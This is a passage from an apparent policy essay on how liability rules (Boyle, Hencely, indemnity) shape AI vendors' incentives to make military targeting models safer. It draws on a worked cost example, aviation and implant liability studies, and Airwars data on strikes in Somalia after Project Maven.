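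In 1991 the law professors Ronald Cass and Clayton Gillette analyzed the contractor defense as a way of allocating public risk by contract. If the government and its supplier can bargain over a risk, they have good reason to assign it to whichever can manage it more cheaply. A government that agrees to bear the risk should pay a lower price and can spend the savings on its own testing.

The military also has its own reasons to want accuracy. Every mistaken strike uses up weapons and time that could have gone to a real target. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. The same researchers found that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed civilians less often. A vendor whose product wasted bombs should therefore lose business, and Crootof accepts that contractors make dependable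 products because they want future contracts.

These are good reasons to let the military decide how fast to work and how much risk to accept, but much weaker reasons to protect a developer whose model makes things up, since fabrication helps nobody. Justice Brennan objected in his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle* decision that the defense applies even if the government never deliberately gave up safety for speed or efficiency.

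The bargaining argument also doesn't account for foreign civilians, the people most likely to die. Officials have a reason to negotiate for equipment that is safer for their own soldiers, but a foreign civilian's death may have no consequences for the officials or the vendor.

A vendor that passes the cost of lawsuits on in its prices still has an incentive to invest in safety. If the government pays a fixed price that covers the expected lawsuits, the vendor keeps whatever it saves by having fewer of them, and a safer competitor can charge less. The incentive disappears only if the government reimburses each vendor's actual losses.

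How much the military values accuracy depends on its leaders. Sullivan notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than using AI that does not always behave as intended. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025. A customer with those priorities is less likely to pay extra for a carefully made product.

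### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, except the 1996 settlement rates. Suppose a developer can add source citations and extra testing to its model for $2 million a year. This would cut the yearly chance of a mistaken strike that causes $1 billion of harm from 2 percent to 1 percent. On average, it would prevent $10 million of harm a year, five times the cost.

The developer will care how much of that harm it would have to pay for. Suppose the families have a 50 percent chance of finding a law to sue under. If they find one, they have a 40 percent chance of defeating the contractor defenses, then a 50 percent chance of getting past the secrecy rules, and then a 50 percent chance of proving their case. Their overall chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5 percent. The developer therefore expects to save only 5 percent of $10 million, or $500,000, and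 does not buy the safety measure.

If a deadly error also gives the developer a 50 percent chance of losing business worth $200 million, cutting the yearly chance of an error by one percentage point saves it an expected $1 million more a year. The total is then $1.5 million, which is still too little to justify the investment.

If the families' chance of winning rose to 10 percent, the developer would break even. Doubling any one of the four chances would be enough. For example, with reliable logs, every family that got past the secrecy rules might be able to prove its case.

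| Who pays after an error | Saved in payments per year | Saved in lost business per year | Total | Does the developer spend $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer always pays for the full harm | $10 million | $1 million | $11 million | Yes |
| The developer pays if the families win, a 5% chance | $0.5 million | $1 million | $1.5 million | No |
| The developer pays if the families win, a 10% chance | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million | Breaks even |
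| The government indemnifies the developer in full | $0 | $1 million | $1 million | No |
| The developer always pays, at 1996 rates | $0.25 million | $1 million | $1.25 million | No |
| The developer always pays, at 1996 rates in today's money | $0.52 million | $1 million | $1.52 million | No |

If the government fully indemnified the developer, the developer would not buy the measure even if the families were certain to win. The government could require the measure in the contract, and would have some financial reason to because it would be paying the judgments. But if the families had only a 5 percent chance of winning, the government would also save just $500,000 a year.

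The last two rows assume that the attacking state pays the families and recovers the money from the developer. Iranian families received an average of about $249,000 per victim in 1996. At that rate, compensation for 100 deaths would be about $25 million, or roughly $52 million in today's money. Paying $52 million after every such strike gives the developer about the same incentive as a 5 percent chance of paying $1 billion. Guaranteed compensation may therefore help the victims a great deal while doing little for safety.

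The example leaves out legal fees, which a vendor pays even when it wins. Including them would make the safety measure slightly more attractive. The example also assumes the developer could pay $1 billion. A small integrator worth $50 million would go bankrupt before paying that much, so the measure would save it only $25,000 a year in expected judgments.

### Small planes after 1994

The best evidence on how liability affects safety comes from other industries. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2008) used this change in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* to study what happens when people lose the right to sue a manufacturer.

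They sampled 20,000 planes from the US registry and tracked their accidents from 1982 to 2003. After the law passed, the chance of an accident fell by about 11 percent for planes over 18 years old relative to younger planes, after adjusting for differences such as model and year built. They found nearly the same drop among planes that turned 18 after 1994. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the law had begun in 1987 and found no drop. The published paper puts the effect at about 13.6 percent, according to Tabarrok's summary on his blog, Marginal Revolution (*Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, 2013).

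Owners and pilots seem to have become more careful because they could no longer expect compensation. Owners retired some planes sooner, and pilots cut their night flying, which is more dangerous, by about two-thirds from an already low level.

This does not mean that protecting AI vendors would save lives. The manufacturers had built these planes at least 18 years earlier and could not redesign them, so the study measures only how careful the users were. Pilots also risk their own lives, while an analyst who accepts a false summary is usually in no danger.

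The paper's mathematical model is more useful here than its results. Suppose an accident causes a loss *L* and the manufacturer pays a share *s* of it. The manufacturer weighs the cost of safety against *sL*, and the user weighs it against the remaining (1 − *s*)*L*. Raising *s* makes the manufacturer more careful and the user less careful, so no value of *s* gives both the full incentive.

After a mistaken strike, the victims' families bear almost the whole loss. If the vendor expects to pay 5 percent of it and the military expects to pay nothing, making the vendor pay more would not weaken the military's incentive to avoid mistakes, because the military already has no financial incentive to do so.

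Liability can also make a product more dangerous by keeping old versions in use. In the years before the 1994 law, the plane makers' liability expenses rose by 775 percent in a decade. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) estimates that this cut sales of new planes by 90 percent, and that the aging fleet then had an accident rate 25 to 35 percent higher. High interest rates probably hurt sales in those years too. Still, AI could have a similar problem. If lawsuits led developers to stop selling newer models to the military, analysts might have to rely on older ones that invent more facts.

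### Medical implants and suppliers that can leave

The strongest evidence that liability drives suppliers away comes from medicine. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its product. Many patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Implants were a minor market for a company as large as DuPont, and it began to withdraw, as did other suppliers.

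Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured how liability risk affected new inventions. They compared US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants because the lawsuits were about them. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to the other devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. The polymer makers' own patenting did not decline significantly.

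In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from liability for medical implants they took no part in designing or making. Implant patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later.

Like DuPont, the developer of a general-purpose model sells the same product to many industries, and the military probably accounts for a small part of its revenue. Galasso and Luo suggest that the same problem might arise with AI, especially where harm is hard to predict and the companies that build on a supplier's product are small enough to go bankrupt. If those companies went bankrupt, the developer would be the obvious company to sue.

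But the study does not show that the lawsuits did more harm than good. Galasso and Luo estimate that losing the new implants cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not subtract the value of any injuries the lawsuits prevented. Patents are also a measure of invention rather than safety. And the Pentagon can offer a developer far more money than a small implant maker could offer DuPont.

Other studies find that liability can encourage invention, because companies look for safer designs. Galasso and Luo describe research from 1993 in which American companies that spent more on liability insurance also spent more on research. In their own 2017 study, they found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits.

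*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a more recent paper by the same authors, suggests that ordinary lawsuits have a limited effect. It found that medical device companies introduced fewer new products in categories that had attracted lawsuits, but did not cut back in other categories or slow their patenting.

Schooner and Siuda-Pfeffer argued that before protecting contractors to keep them from leaving, Congress should look for evidence that too few qualified companies will compete for the work or that insurers will not cover it. Insurance may well be a problem for AI vendors, because standard policies exclude war. There does not seem to be a shortage of companies, since the Pentagon was still using models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia six months after *Hencely* made it easier to sue contractors.

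Which companies leave also matters, not only how many. If the most careful developers left first, the military would have to choose among the less careful ones.

### Whether mistakes cost vendors business

In the worked example, a 75 percent chance of losing the $200 million of business would make the safety measure worthwhile even if the families' chance of winning stayed at 5 percent. The real chance of losing the business is probably lower for an integrator like Palantir. In March 2026, the month after the Minab school strike, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding, according to Foreign Policy In Focus. Maven also has more than 100,000 users, so replacing it would be slow and expensive.

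Foreign customers have kept buying too. Poland awarded Palantir a $300 million contract for software that will reach every branch of its military (Udinmwen, *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*, December 4, 2026). The contract shows that controversy alone has not stopped sales, but it is weak evidence that customers ignore mistakes, because nobody has shown that Maven contributed to the mistake at Minab.

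A model developer is easier to replace. In 2025 the Pentagon signed parallel contracts with four developers, which Sullivan points out protects the Pentagon if any one of them fails. Maven's users can already choose between models, and the Pentagon moved its Maven work off Claude within months. So a developer could quickly lose the military's business after a serious error.

But officials can punish a developer for an error only if they trace it to that developer's model. If nobody saved the summary in the running example, the model's developer might keep the contract, and other customers would have no reason to worry. Secrecy therefore weakens the commercial penalty as well as the legal one.

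Vendors seem to care about their reputation for protecting civilians. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (November 2026) described the company's "focus on civilian protection" and linked it to the challenge Palantir faces in a divided Washington. That same month, a spokesperson said Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. Politics may be putting more pressure on the company than the courts are. But changing a sales pitch is much cheaper than changing a product, and the pitch is not evidence that Maven makes fewer mistakes.

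Published tests would be better evidence. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the leading developers largely set their own safety standards, and the tests that determine whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover military decision support or the law of armed conflict. Developers may run such tests privately or on classified networks. If so, outsiders cannot tell how well the models did, and a developer that tests its models properly gets little public credit for it.

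Shoker and Dorsey also describe a tool that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence says it built to add information about civilians to Maven. The Pentagon reports that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 percent in an Army exercise. This reduction would be very useful if the results were accurate, but the figure measures only speed.

### What happened when Maven reached Somalia

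Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, has published the only before-and-after comparison of this kind, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). Project Maven's computer vision reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi looked at the strikes that followed and found no evidence that the software had reduced harm.

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures. The deaths are minimum counts.

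| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so more frequent strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. This is consistent with Maven's purpose, which was to help the military find more targets and strike them faster. The increase also shows why a more accurate model does not always save lives. If a model halves the error rate but the military triples its strikes, mistaken strikes rise by half.

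The comparison cannot show that Maven caused the deaths, because the rules for strikes changed around the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement of near certainty that strikes would not harm civilians. The looser rules covered only the last nine months of the earlier period but all of the later one, so they could easily explain much of the difference. The military also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and made more use of private contractors.

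Nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven, and strike counts are also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States, although the warning concerns data from 2023.

The program's history is better evidence about incentives than the casualty figures are. The journalist Katrina Manson reports in her book *Project Maven* that the first models detected less than 30 percent of objects correctly in unfamiliar terrain and difficult conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Those figures may not describe Somalia, but she writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" there as in more prominent wars. If the military tried out unproven software where mistakes would cause it the least trouble, the people living there bore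 the risk of the experiment, which is what Crootof and Sullivan worry about.

### Whether civilian lawsuits make military models safer

Developers face a much greater threat of lawsuits from their ordinary customers than from the families of people killed abroad. If a hospital's model falsely reports an allergy or a bank's model falsely reports a debt, the injured person can sue without overcoming the contractor defenses or the state secrets privilege. Because the military often buys a version of the same model, it may benefit from safety work the developer did for other customers.

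Even a small benefit could matter. In the worked example, adding source citations would lose the developer $500,000 a year. If the citations also saved it $500,000 a year in claims involving hospitals and banks, it would break even.

Pressure from civilian customers works best for fixing general weaknesses, such as inventing facts when summarizing a long document. It works much less well for problems that only the military has. A hospital, for example, will not discover that a model confuses two Persian words for military buildings. According to Shoker and Dorsey, developers also often train models to keep users engaged, which can encourage people to accept the answers. The civilian market may therefore make a model worse for targeting in this respect.

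The benefit also shrinks as military versions diverge from civilian ones. The Pentagon now uses "military-tuned" models, and retraining a model can undo some of the developer's improvements. If the military asks for fewer refusals and caveats, it may be removing features that civilian lawsuits encouraged. Officials also test each new version before anyone uses it in operations, so analysts may wait months for an improvement that hospitals already have.

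Civilian lawsuits give an integrator less reason to improve its targeting software, because civilian customers such as hospitals don't use it and their patients won't sue over its design. The software's screen would show an analyst the source passage beside a false claim, but the integrator's reasons to improve that screen come almost entirely from the military.

### Safety work and paperwork

Legal rules also influence which safety work a vendor pays for, and some of them make paperwork a better investment than a safer product. Suppose the developer in the worked example spends $100,000 to have an official review and approve its model's error rate. The approval cuts the families' chance of defeating the contractor defenses from 40 percent to 10 percent, and their overall chance of winning from 5 percent to 1.25 percent. The developer's expected judgments fall from $1 million a year to $250,000.

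The approval therefore costs $100,000 and saves $750,000 in judgments, but it prevents no deaths. The safety measure costs $2 million and would save only $500,000 in judgments, or $125,000 once the official has signed.

An approval can still make people safer if the official reads the error rate and acts on it, by restricting how analysts use the model or insisting on a fix. *Boyle* is supposed to work this way, but it fails if the official signs without understanding the error rate, the kind of rubber stamp Brennan worried about.

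Another problem with *Boyle* is that a vendor must disclose the dangers it knows about but does not have to look for others. The justices limited the duty this way because they did not want to put a contractor at risk for every defect it failed to identify. But the limit matters more for AI than for helicopters, because a language model's weaknesses are hard to see without testing. A developer that never tests its model on long intelligence reports has no bad result to disclose, so the rule can reward it for not testing.

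*Hencely* gives vendors a reason to follow their contracts. The day after the ruling, a lawyer at Bracewell (2026) told contractors not to cut corners unless they could prove that the government had directed them to. Vendors should therefore be more careful about the tests they have promised to run, but they may also become reluctant to promise any.

| Rule | Safety work it rewards | What the vendor can neglect |
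|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Tests that a careful company would run, and fixes for the problems they reveal | Precautions beyond what a court would expect |
| Liability for defective design | Safer designs, such as summaries that cite their sources | Dangers that victims are unlikely to be able to prove |
| Failure to warn | Specific warnings and published error rates | Fixing the problem after disclosing it |
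| *Boyle* | Getting officials to approve precise specifications, and disclosing known dangers | Looking for unknown dangers |
| *Hencely* | Doing the work in the contract and keeping records of instructions | Anything the contract leaves out |
| Full immunity or indemnity | Whatever the military asks for | Harm that the military does not care about |
| War torts, under which the attacking state pays | Whatever a state that wants to pay less demands from its suppliers | Everything else, unless the state can recover money from the vendor |

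The Pentagon could correct much of this through its contracts. It could require each vendor to measure how often its model invents facts in realistic intelligence reports and to give officials the result. A vendor that skipped the test or hid a bad result would then risk losing its contractor defenses. Officials would also know the error rate before deciding how much checking analysts should do.
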